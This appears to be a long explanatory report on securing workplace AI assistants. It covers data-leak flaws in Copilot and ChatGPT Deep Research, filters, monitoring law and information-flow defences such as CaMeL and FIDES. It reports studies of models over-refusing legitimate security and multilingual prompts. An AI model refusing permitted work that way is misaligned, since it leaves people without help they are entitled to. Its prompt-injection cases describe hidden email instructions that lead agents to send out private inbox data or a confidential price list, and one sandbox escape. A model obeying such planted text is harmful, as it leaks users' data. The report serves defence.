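| Files that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
| Images in Copilot's answers | 15 November 2026 |

Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so some stayed open for about three months. Cato knows of no attacks on real customers. It sells AI security products, which gives it a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of Microsoft's protections, but Microsoft had to fix all three flaws.

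As Faisal points out, new abilities such as writing files and running code gave Copilot new ways to leak data. Even a complete list from early 2025 of the ways data could leave would have been out of date. The researchers also got around the sandbox that was supposed to keep the code off the network, so protections inside an application can fail, just as filters can.

Purview's rule against external emails would probably have kept the attackers' emails away from Copilot, along with every genuine customer's email.

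### The Copilot labelling fault

Some companies had set up a DLP policy to keep emails labelled "Confidential" out of Copilot's answers. On 21 January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising these emails anyway, without any attack. Microsoft issued an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes the exposure to a mistake in Microsoft's code that let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. It is unclear when the fault began, because it may have existed before anyone noticed and complained.

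According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft emphasised that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because people can normally open their own drafts and sent emails. It also makes the fault much less serious than a leak to strangers. But the policy was meant to keep the emails away from Copilot, whoever was asking. An employee could also paste Copilot's summary into an unlabelled document.

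The emails already had the right label and the policy was correct, but Microsoft's software didn't apply the policy, so a better detector wouldn't have helped. Office 365 IT Pros notes that Microsoft could easily have tested the Sent Items folder before release.

Customers can run that test too. After the fix, the writer at Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. The furniture shop could put a similar email in every folder and repeat the question each month.

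Companies can also misunderstand what a label covers, even when it works as designed. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation that Copilot ignored labelled content in certain Office apps but could still use it in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the label only in Word could have wrongly concluded that Copilot ignored the content everywhere.

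### Traffic that never reaches the filter

A company's own filter can't check data that leaves from somebody else's servers. Researchers demonstrated this with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can browse the web and, if the user connects it, read a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research collect private data from the inbox and send it from OpenAI's servers to an attacker's website.

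Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers, and the request that carried the data out was sent from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the leak might therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's endpoint software logs. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of real victims.

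If the furniture shop had connected its email to such a service, its web gateway might have recorded only an employee asking for a report, and a more accurate detector there would have made no difference.

These incidents involve different failures, which need different fixes:

| Failure | What happened | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The filter checked the text and let it through | EchoLeak's email and Microsoft's classifier | A better detector, though some misses would remain |
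| Unenforced policy | The rule was right, but the software didn't apply it | The Copilot labelling fault | Correct code and regular tests |
| Traffic outside the filter | The filter never received the text | ShadowLeak and a company's own gateway | A check at the provider, or no connection to the data |

One incident can involve more than one of these failures. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and a customer's AI gateway would never have received the prompt that Copilot built from it.

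A filter can also miss an attack that uses a trusted domain. In June 2026, researchers at Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which attackers could exploit if a user clicked one link. The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so web filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft has since dealt with the flaw.

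### The case for partial detection

Defenders of filters can accept most of these limits and still recommend filters, because one that catches most attacks makes attackers work harder for each success. Its logs can also help a company notice an attack early or investigate it later.

David C similarly argues that logs can help reveal attackers, who will probably make failed attempts before an attack works. David C recommends responding to failed tool calls and logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean recording everything that goes into and out of the model.

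How much time and money a filter adds to an attack depends on how much each attempt takes. If a filter stops 90% of injections, attempts are independent, and every injection that gets past the filter works, the attacker needs ten attempts on average for one success, instead of one without the filter.

| Cost of one attempt | Average cost of a success without the filter | Average cost of a success with the filter |
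|---|---|---|
| $0.001 (an email) | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| $20 (a new customer account with a verified phone number) | $20 | $200 |

These prices are invented, but they show why the same filter could discourage an attacker who needs a new account for every jailbreak and barely affect one who sends emails in bulk. Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker sends everyone the same text, because wording that gets past the filter once may work at every company that uses that filter.

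The argument about failed attempts holds only if the defender can record them. An attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant, or download the same open detector, and practise privately, so that the target receives only the finished attack. A filter tuned to one company's traffic is harder to copy, so tuning may improve security as well as accuracy.

A log of alerts contains nothing about an attack that the filter missed, so investigators need the full text of prompts and answers. If the furniture shop keeps this text, it can search it when researchers publish a new attack to find out whether anyone used that attack against the shop. But the shop must then protect another large collection of sensitive data. With a service like Deep Research, the provider may hold the only useful records.

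Partial detection is most useful when the company can recover from a successful attack. A shop can correct a false promise of a refund if somebody notices it. But it cannot recall a customer list that has reached a stranger, and could use a log entry only to work out whom to notify. The filter may do harm if managers rely on it and give an assistant access that they would otherwise have refused.

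David C suggests asking what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. A filter that stops most attempts is probably enough if the worst result is an embarrassing answer, but it isn't enough if a single miss could expose the customer list. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

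## What changes when harmful content and employee prompts become security policy?

Palo Alto Networks (2025) added toxic content detection to its AI security product in March 2025. On the same screen where they set rules for card numbers and prompt injection, administrators can now decide whether a company's AI applications may discuss violence, drugs or suicide. Web gateways have long blocked gambling and pornography sites, but this setting applies to what people write.

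### Harm categories in two consoles

Vendors differ in how they define settings for harmful content. Two examples are Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS and Microsoft Foundry, a service for building applications and agents on language models.

| | Prisma AIRS | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | One "toxic content" setting for hate speech, sexual content, violence, crime, regulated substances, self-harm and profanity | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm |
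| Levels | Moderate (possibly toxic, with some ambiguity) and High (little or no ambiguity) | Safe, low, medium and high severity |
| Default for text | Allow at both levels | Block at medium and above |

The word "high" means different things in Palo Alto Networks' and Microsoft's consoles. Palo Alto Networks' *Defend* defines it by how clearly the text is toxic, and Google Cloud also bases its levels on confidence. Microsoft grades the severity of the content. Calling a supervisor a "damn fool" is unmistakable but mild profanity. A remark that the supervisor "should check his brakes tonight" is ambiguous, but could be a death threat. A company that switches products and copies its old settings could change its policy without noticing.

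Vendors choose the defaults, and many customers probably keep them. Palo Alto's default blocks no toxic content, even after an administrator turns detection on. Microsoft assigns its standard filter to models automatically, and only someone with the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher can change it. That person runs the cloud account and may never have dealt with harassment or mental health. In 2024, customers who wanted full control of the filters also had to apply to Microsoft, and only "managed customers" could apply, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*.

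A text that is allowed may still leave a record. Automation Anywhere, which makes software for automating office work, blocks nothing by default but scans every prompt and logs a toxicity score for each.

The label in the log matters too. In Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases*, the scanner returns the category "malicious" for toxic content, leaked data and prompt injection alike, and the sample requests include a user name. Separate fields identify the detector, but anyone who reads only the category could not tell a user in distress from an attacker. Cisco's filter does better because, according to the AI gateway maker TrueFoundry, it reports safety, security and privacy violations separately.

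### Why harmful content is harder to write rules for

The furniture shop's customer list has an owner, who can label it and decide who may receive it. If the list reaches a competitor, everyone at the shop will agree that it leaked.

A description of how people forge receipts has no owner in this sense. A shop's fraud team needs it for training, and a dishonest customer could use it to get refunds. Microsoft tries to account for purpose by grading violent or sexual terms as "safe" when they appear in medical, journalistic, scientific and similar contexts. But the detector infers the context from the text, so a user could mislead it by falsely claiming to be a journalist.

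*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested this problem with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. Its main detectors were probes, which look for signs of risk in a model's internal activity. It found that the probes, at their preset thresholds, blocked most of the harmless requests. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many of the harmful ones.

Whether content counts as harmful also depends on who reads it. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety test from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, because the rules differ between them. They kept only texts that at least four of five language models had labelled the same way, then asked speakers of each language to judge a sample. The speakers agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. People can also disagree about whether a file is confidential, but its owner can settle the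 question.

Some categories would be awkward for any employer to enforce. For example, Cisco's list includes "Social Division & Polarization", which could cover an employee's question about a strike.

### A message about self-harm

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop writes to the company's assistant: "I keep thinking about hurting myself and I can't face work tomorrow. How do I ask for sick leave?"

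If the filter blocks the message, the employee gets an error and no information about sick leave. Nobody else learns that anything is wrong. The shop's monthly report may count the message as blocked harmful content. With Prisma AIRS, an administrator who only wanted to block swearing could cause this, because the same setting also covers messages like this one.

An alert to the security team reaches a person who, unlike a chatbot, might get help to an employee in immediate danger. But a security analyst probably has no training for this and may not read the alert until after the weekend. The alert also reveals the employee's health to colleagues and records it in a system meant for investigating attacks. Other employees who hear about it may decide never to mention similar problems.

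A supportive answer could urge the employee to call emergency services if they are in danger, give a crisis line number and explain how to ask for sick leave. This keeps the matter private and costs the shop almost nothing. But the assistant may misjudge how serious the situation is, and nobody will check whether the employee called anyone.

The supportive answer seems the best default. The shop could let such prompts through and check only the answers for instructions or encouragement to self-harm. Foundry allows this because, according to Microsoft, an agent can have different settings for the user's prompt, its tool calls and its final answer. The shop would still have to test that the filter doesn't remove the crisis line from the answer.

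If the company also wants a person to follow up, the alert should go to someone trained for it, such as an occupational health service, and only when there are signs of immediate danger. The company should tell employees about this in advance. Whoever receives the alert should remember that the employee who sent the prompt may be fine, since a customer service employee might have pasted in a customer's message, or a personnel officer might be writing a leaflet on suicide prevention.

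### Who gets blocked by mistake

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the texts. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted an insult in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. These are some of the results for the two larger guard models, which are language models trained to judge safety:

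| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Hindi speakers get the fewest false alarms with both models, but also the worst protection. A company that counted only complaints about wrongly blocked messages would think it served Hindi speakers best.

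These false-positive rates don't apply to ordinary office traffic. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, a Qwen3Guard model did far better on clearly harmless prompts. Sabadin and colleagues chose difficult texts and used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. People also disagreed about some of the texts, and French annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless ones hateful. Two of that study's three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. But the differences between languages in how much hate the models missed are far too large for these caveats to explain.

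Small differences in error rates between languages can easily be due to chance. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a company tests it on 100 texts per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. With about 200 texts per language, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others.

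Models' own refusals also vary by language in ways that are hard to predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. An Olmo model refused 47.9% of them in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic, while a Llama model refused 11.3% in Czech and 25.0% in Amharic. Extra safety training in many languages cut the Llama model's rates to 0% in both languages, so developers who look for this problem can fix much of it.

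Safety filters can block harmless prompts more often in some English dialects than in others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety tools for image generators, including PromptGuard, which is unrelated to Meta's Prompt Guard 2. PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points above the baseline. A comparison with misspelled prompts suggested that the dialect itself, and not just unusual spelling, caused the gap. PromptGuard had almost no gap for Indian English, and another tool had almost none for African American English.

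Words for groups of people can also set off detectors. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. When they replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority group in otherwise identical sentences, the hate scores usually rose, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ groups. The vendors have probably changed these services since.

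Part of such a gap can come from the test itself. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that a GLM language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the test used the same wording for every group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. A gap in missed hate speech mostly remained after this correction.

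People in some professions have to write about dangerous things, and language models sometimes refuse to help them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all of them had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Among the types of task, the refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

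Saying that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention, the rate fell to 13.7%. These were refusals by older models, not by filters, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. Refusing such prompts also makes some sense, since attackers claim to be authorised too.

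A company knows who works in its security team, so its filter doesn't have to rely on such claims. An administrator can give those employees a different policy. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers may affect legitimate security work, and it invites researchers and teams to apply for more permissive models.

### Harms without harmful words

A content filter would miss most serious mistakes by a workplace assistant because the text is polite. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a wardrobe when she has 30. The answer contains no hate, violence or personal data, but she may lose her refund.

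Some products check for this separately. Prisma AIRS can compare an answer with the documents the application gave the model, and flag claims that are missing from those documents or contradict them. This would catch the wrong deadline if the application supplied the current returns policy. If it supplied last year's policy, the check would approve a wrong answer that matched it.

Unfair decisions are even harder to detect from a single text. Suppose the assistant screens 200 job applicants and recommends 30 of the 100 who are under 50, but only 10 of the 100 who are 50 or older. Each of the 160 rejection letters could be courteous. The shop would notice the difference only if it compared outcomes by age, and it would then have to check whether the applicants' qualifications explained it.

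Over-reliance is a problem in how people use the answers. An employee who approves 200 suggested refunds in a row without opening one complaint has stopped checking them, but the prompts wouldn't show it. The shop could measure this by adding a few wrong suggestions and counting how many the employee catches. A manager can't detect any of these problems from a dashboard that reports zero harmful answers.

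### What the logs hold and who reads them

Filters block text and also create records of what employees do. Microsoft Purview's audit log records when and how someone used an AI application, which files the application opened, and those files' sensitivity labels. Microsoft also stores the prompts and responses in the user's mailbox.

Several groups of people can search these records:

- Auditors and security staff can search the log of AI activity.
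- Compliance staff can search prompts and responses for misconduct.
- Insider-risk analysts receive signals from Microsoft's services and other sources, including signs of risky AI use. These signs also go to Microsoft's tool for investigating attacks.
- Lawyers and investigators can search a mailbox for all AI activity and export it as evidence.

Purview replaces names with pseudonyms in its insider-risk and compliance tools and restricts access by role. This helps, but the prompt itself often identifies its writer. In a small shop, few people could have written "Help me tell Dana in returns that I'm pregnant." Restricting access by role also protects little if one IT manager holds every role.

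A company can delete prompts automatically after a set time, but if several retention rules apply to the same prompt, Purview keeps it for the longest period. A company that promises to delete everything after 30 days therefore can't keep that promise if a legal hold or another rule requires five years.

Employers should also read vendors' privacy claims carefully. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Cisco said that its filter does not store personal data, but that it creates an event with "relevant details" whenever a prompt breaks a rule. If those details can be traced to an employee, European law would treat them as personal data.

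### The employer's case and the employee's objection

The employer has good reasons to monitor. Customers trusted the shop with their addresses and card numbers, and the shop must protect that data and investigate any leak. The interviews in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* showed that monitoring uncovers leaks. A log can also clear an employee if a hidden instruction in an email caused their account to leak a customer list.

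Employees can accept all this and still object to a permanent record of their prompts. They ask chatbots how to word a complaint about a manager, what a diagnosis means or whether their pay is fair, often before they have decided to tell anyone. A company may collect these prompts to stop leaks and later use them to judge performance. If employees fear this, some will use their own phones instead, where the company has no protection.

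The employer's reasons support a narrower system than the software allows. The employer can block a card number without keeping a permanent copy of the prompt. Investigators need the full text, but the employer could keep it for a short time, require two people to approve access, and forbid managers to use it in appraisals. It could also give employees a plain list of what it records. These limits would make some slow thefts harder to reconstruct, which seems acceptable for most companies.

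### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to prompt logs. An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, usually its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against employees' rights. Consent rarely works as a basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The employer must also tell employees what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs it. Systematic monitoring usually requires a written risk assessment beforehand. The GDPR gives health information extra protection, so logging a message about self-harm needs a stronger justification than logging a routine question.

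National employment law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Human rights law also limits workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's private messages on a work chat account and dismissed him. Although the company had banned personal use, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew about the monitoring and its extent, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. A rule against personal prompts would therefore not by itself entitle an employer to read them all.

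The EU's AI Act adds separate duties, and lawmakers changed several of the dates in July 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on AI that infers emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and a first duty on AI literacy |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, including a softer literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and national authorities' powers to enforce them |
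| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that analyse only written text from the ban, so a detector for distressed prompts would probably be legal under this rule. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, which the European Union expressly left intact when it amended the AI Act.

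The new literacy duty requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. It is the duty most closely related to over-reliance. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice once each country has set up its authority.

The later date for high-risk systems matters most for monitoring. According to National Law Review, the postponement to December 2027 covers AI used in employment. The high-risk category includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees as insider risks could well qualify, while a rule that masks card numbers probably would not. From that date, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. The GDPR already requires employers to provide much of this information,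 so the delay does not justify monitoring staff in secret.

Some tools may escape the new duties for longer. According to the amendment, a vendor that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Security vendors update their software constantly, and it is unclear how large an update has to be to count as a significant change. An employer would need to ask the vendor when the insider-risk tool first went on sale and what has changed since.

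## Which protections have to be built inside the application?

Detectors, content settings and prompt logs deal with text. If a hidden instruction gets past them and the model follows it, the damage depends on what the application lets the model do. David C therefore recommends concentrating on non-LLM safeguards that limit a system's actions. These safeguards work the same way whether the cause is an attack or a model error.

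### Narrow permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The furniture shop's refund agent needs to read the order a customer is complaining about and refund the card used to pay for it. It doesn't need to see the customer list, choose a different card or refund more than the price. If the payment system enforces those limits, a $900 refund for a $90 chair fails, regardless of why the agent tried it.

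The same applies to files. According to Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, argues that an agent can't leak a file it can't read. A company decides which documents and logins an agent can access, whereas controls on the model's behaviour only make bad outcomes less likely.

David C cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the shop's agent is reading a customer's email, it could look up her orders, as she can, but not open the supplier contracts.

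Many company agents have the combination that Willison warned about. They can access private data, read outsiders' text and send data out. McKerchar describes such agents in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos. Removing any one of the three abilities is enough to stop attackers from stealing data through instructions injected into an email. For example, an assistant that only summarises complaints for employees does not need to send anything.

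In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of narrow permissions on the AgentDojo benchmark. The model first chose the tools it needed for the task, and the agent lost access to the rest. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The remaining 20 probably got through because the tools a task needs can also do harm. For example, an agent that answers emails needs a tool for sending them, which an injected instruction could misuse.

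Fixed permissions also don't change based on what the agent has already read. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a login for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the same login becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

### Approval by a person

An application can also ask someone for approval before it takes a consequential action, such as paying money, deleting records or sending data outside the company. This works well when the action is rare and the person has enough information to judge it.

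Human approval works badly when requests are frequent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the refund agent asks for approval on all 200 daily complaints, the employee will soon click "yes" without reading. The shop could instead require approval only for refunds over $300 and let the payment system enforce the price limit on the rest.

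The wording of the request also matters, since "Allow the agent to send an email?" gives the employee almost no information. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests highlighting where untrusted data came from, or what the agent would share and with whom. An employee who reads "This would send the supplier price list to someone outside the company" has a real chance of noticing a problem.

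### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six ways to design an agent so that text from outsiders can't trigger consequential actions. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection may still affect |
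|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Any further step that depends on the results | Very little |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | Changing the plan after reading | The content of messages it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model checks each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Detailed notes that combine several documents | The answer about that one document |
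| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outsiders' text and has no tools | Plans that depend on the full text | The text that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the program handles any outside data | Reacting to anything the program doesn't cover | The content of messages it sends |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the prompt that would have improved the answer | Steps taken before the removal |

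The right pattern depends on the job. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. The shop's website chatbot could use an action-selector to send customers a link to their last order or to the returns page. It would be less pleasant to talk to, but instructions hidden in a product review couldn't make it do anything else.

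An action-selector would be useless to an employee who wants help answering complaints, because writing a reply requires reading the complaint. For email assistants, the paper considers plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. All three can prevent malicious text in an email from changing which actions the assistant takes, but they don't necessarily keep false claims out of what it writes. For example, the customer's hidden line about a promised refund could still end up in a summary.

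### One email under two kinds of rule

Information-flow control goes further by tracking where data came from and enforcing rules on where it may go or what it may influence. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who could read every piece may read the result.

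Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to answer the unread emails. One is from a stranger who claims to represent a delivery firm and politely asks any AI assistant to attach the supplier price list so the firm can prepare a quote. The price list is labeled "Confidential", and only the employee and the purchasing manager may read it. The agent accepts the request. The detector's score in this table is invented.

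| Step | Text filter | Rule on origin and label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | Scores it 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, and lets it through | Marks it untrusted, with the employee and the stranger as readers |
| The agent opens the price list | Finds no attack in it | Marks it confidential, with the employee and the purchasing manager as readers |
| The agent tries to send the list to the stranger | Finds no card numbers or harmful content and lets it through | Blocks the email or asks the employee |

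The rule stops the outgoing email for two reasons. First, the agent has read untrusted text, so it may not take a consequential action without approval. Second, the stranger isn't an authorised reader. The authorised readers of the stranger's email are {employee, stranger}, and those of the price list are {employee, purchasing manager}. Only the employee is in both sets, so only the employee may receive a message that draws on both.

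A better detector might have scored the email 0.7, and then the filter would have blocked it too. But the score depends on the email's wording, while the rule applies however the stranger phrases the request. Unlike the filter, the rule would also interrupt an employee who really wanted to send the price list to a delivery firm.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with information-flow control. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

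*CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the mechanism. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to answer the wardrobe complaint, the program might look like this:

```
email = read_email("wardrobe complaint")
order = find_order(email.sender)
reply = reader("Draft a reply about this order", email, order)
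send_email(email.sender, reply)
```

Here, "reader" is a quarantined model that can process the email but has no tools. A hidden instruction in the email can change the text of the reply, but it can't add a fifth line to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. In this example, the customer may read her own order, so the reply can go to her. If the program had used the price list to write the reply, the policy would have denied the call in the last line.

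According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of function "comparatively modest". But in a later comparison on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its own system, ELBA, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced. ELBA's developers had an interest in this result, and it covers only one of AgentDojo's four environments, but it suggests that CaMeL's strict policies block a good deal of legitimate work in the Slack tasks.

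### FIDES

In FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing the whole program in advance. FIDES keeps track of the labels on everything the model has read.

If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have a quarantined model process it. This keeps the main model's context trusted for longer, so the main model can still take consequential actions.

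An agent's next action sometimes depends on untrusted text, such as when it should create a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's output to "true" or "false" and show that output to the main model. The output still comes from untrusted text, but a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. A company can decide for each tool whether to accept the remaining risk.

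FIDES enforces two basic policies before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** a consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of action and its inputs are trusted. A company can relax this for some inputs, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient field.
- **Confidentiality:** data may go only to people who are all authorised to read it.

The formal guarantee covers direct flows of confidential data, but not everything an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that ruling out such inferences would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly do anything visible after reading confidential data.

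They tested FIDES with the GPT-4o model. This table shows successful injections, after they corrected cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
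| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies provide the guarantee, since even the basic agent allowed no successful injections with them. They also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, and FIDES recovers some of that loss by hiding text in variables. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the basic agent with policies 42%, and FIDES with policies 50%.

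FIDES therefore lost 34 percentage points compared with the unprotected agent. It lost about 24 of them before any policy applied, largely because GPT-4o struggled to work with variables. Better models should reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks under policies, up from 41%. The other 10 points are harder to recover because they result from the policies working as intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a system that protects against injected instructions has to treat as suspicious.

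The zero in the table was measured with labels that covered every place where an attack could appear, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't have such a list. It would probably have to label more data as untrusted to be safe, and would complete fewer tasks as a result.

### Successors and production use

Much of the research in 2026 tries to recover the lost tasks. One cause of the losses is label creep, in which a result picks up labels from data that didn't influence it. If the shop's agent reads ten emails and answers one, a cautious system treats the answer as drawing on all ten. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call and drops the other labels. Under a policy like FIDES's, it let through none of 34 attack calls. But 34 calls is a small sample, and the method replaces a strict rule with an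 estimate.

*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and, when a policy blocks an action, automatically searches for a permitted way to continue. ELBA lets the model that reads outsiders' text use tools as well, but restricts those tools once the model has read something untrusted.

Other successors extend the guarantees. *SPA* (2026) extends them to agents that continue from one request to the next, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* to several agents working together. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs. These extensions matter because *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for arbitrary agents that write their own code.

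Information-flow control has begun to appear in software that companies can install, mostly as an experiment. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental and has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding assistant. That version doesn't yet cover all tools.

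Simpler forms of containment are already in wide use. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* summarises Anthropic's account of how its products combine isolated environments and limits on outgoing connections with classifiers and other defences. Anthropic still had several security incidents, some involving prompt injection.

### What model training adds

Model providers train their models to prioritize the operator's and user's instructions over instructions in documents. This requires no extra work from the customer, and it can help where a flow rule doesn't. If the employee only asks for a summary of the complaint, there is no tool call to block, so the model itself has to ignore the hidden line about the refund.

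Training a model to resist injected instructions also makes strict rules less annoying for employees. Suppose 1,000 injected emails reach the shop's agent. A model that follows 20% of them attempts 200 forbidden actions, and one that follows 1% attempts 10. The rule blocks every attempt in both cases, but an employee has far fewer approval requests to read with the second model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that training gives some protection, but no guarantee. Microsoft's engineers agree that modern models resist obvious attacks well, but point out that "the agent only has to be wrong once". A buyer also can't inspect the training. Training is therefore a good reason to prefer one model over another, but it isn't enough to justify giving an agent access to the customer list.

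### Sensitivity labels and exit rules

DLP already includes the confidentiality half of information-flow control. A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" is a confidentiality label, and a rule against sending labelled files outside the company restricts where data may go. In the price list example, an ordinary DLP rule on the file's label could have stopped the attachment without having to assess the stranger's email.

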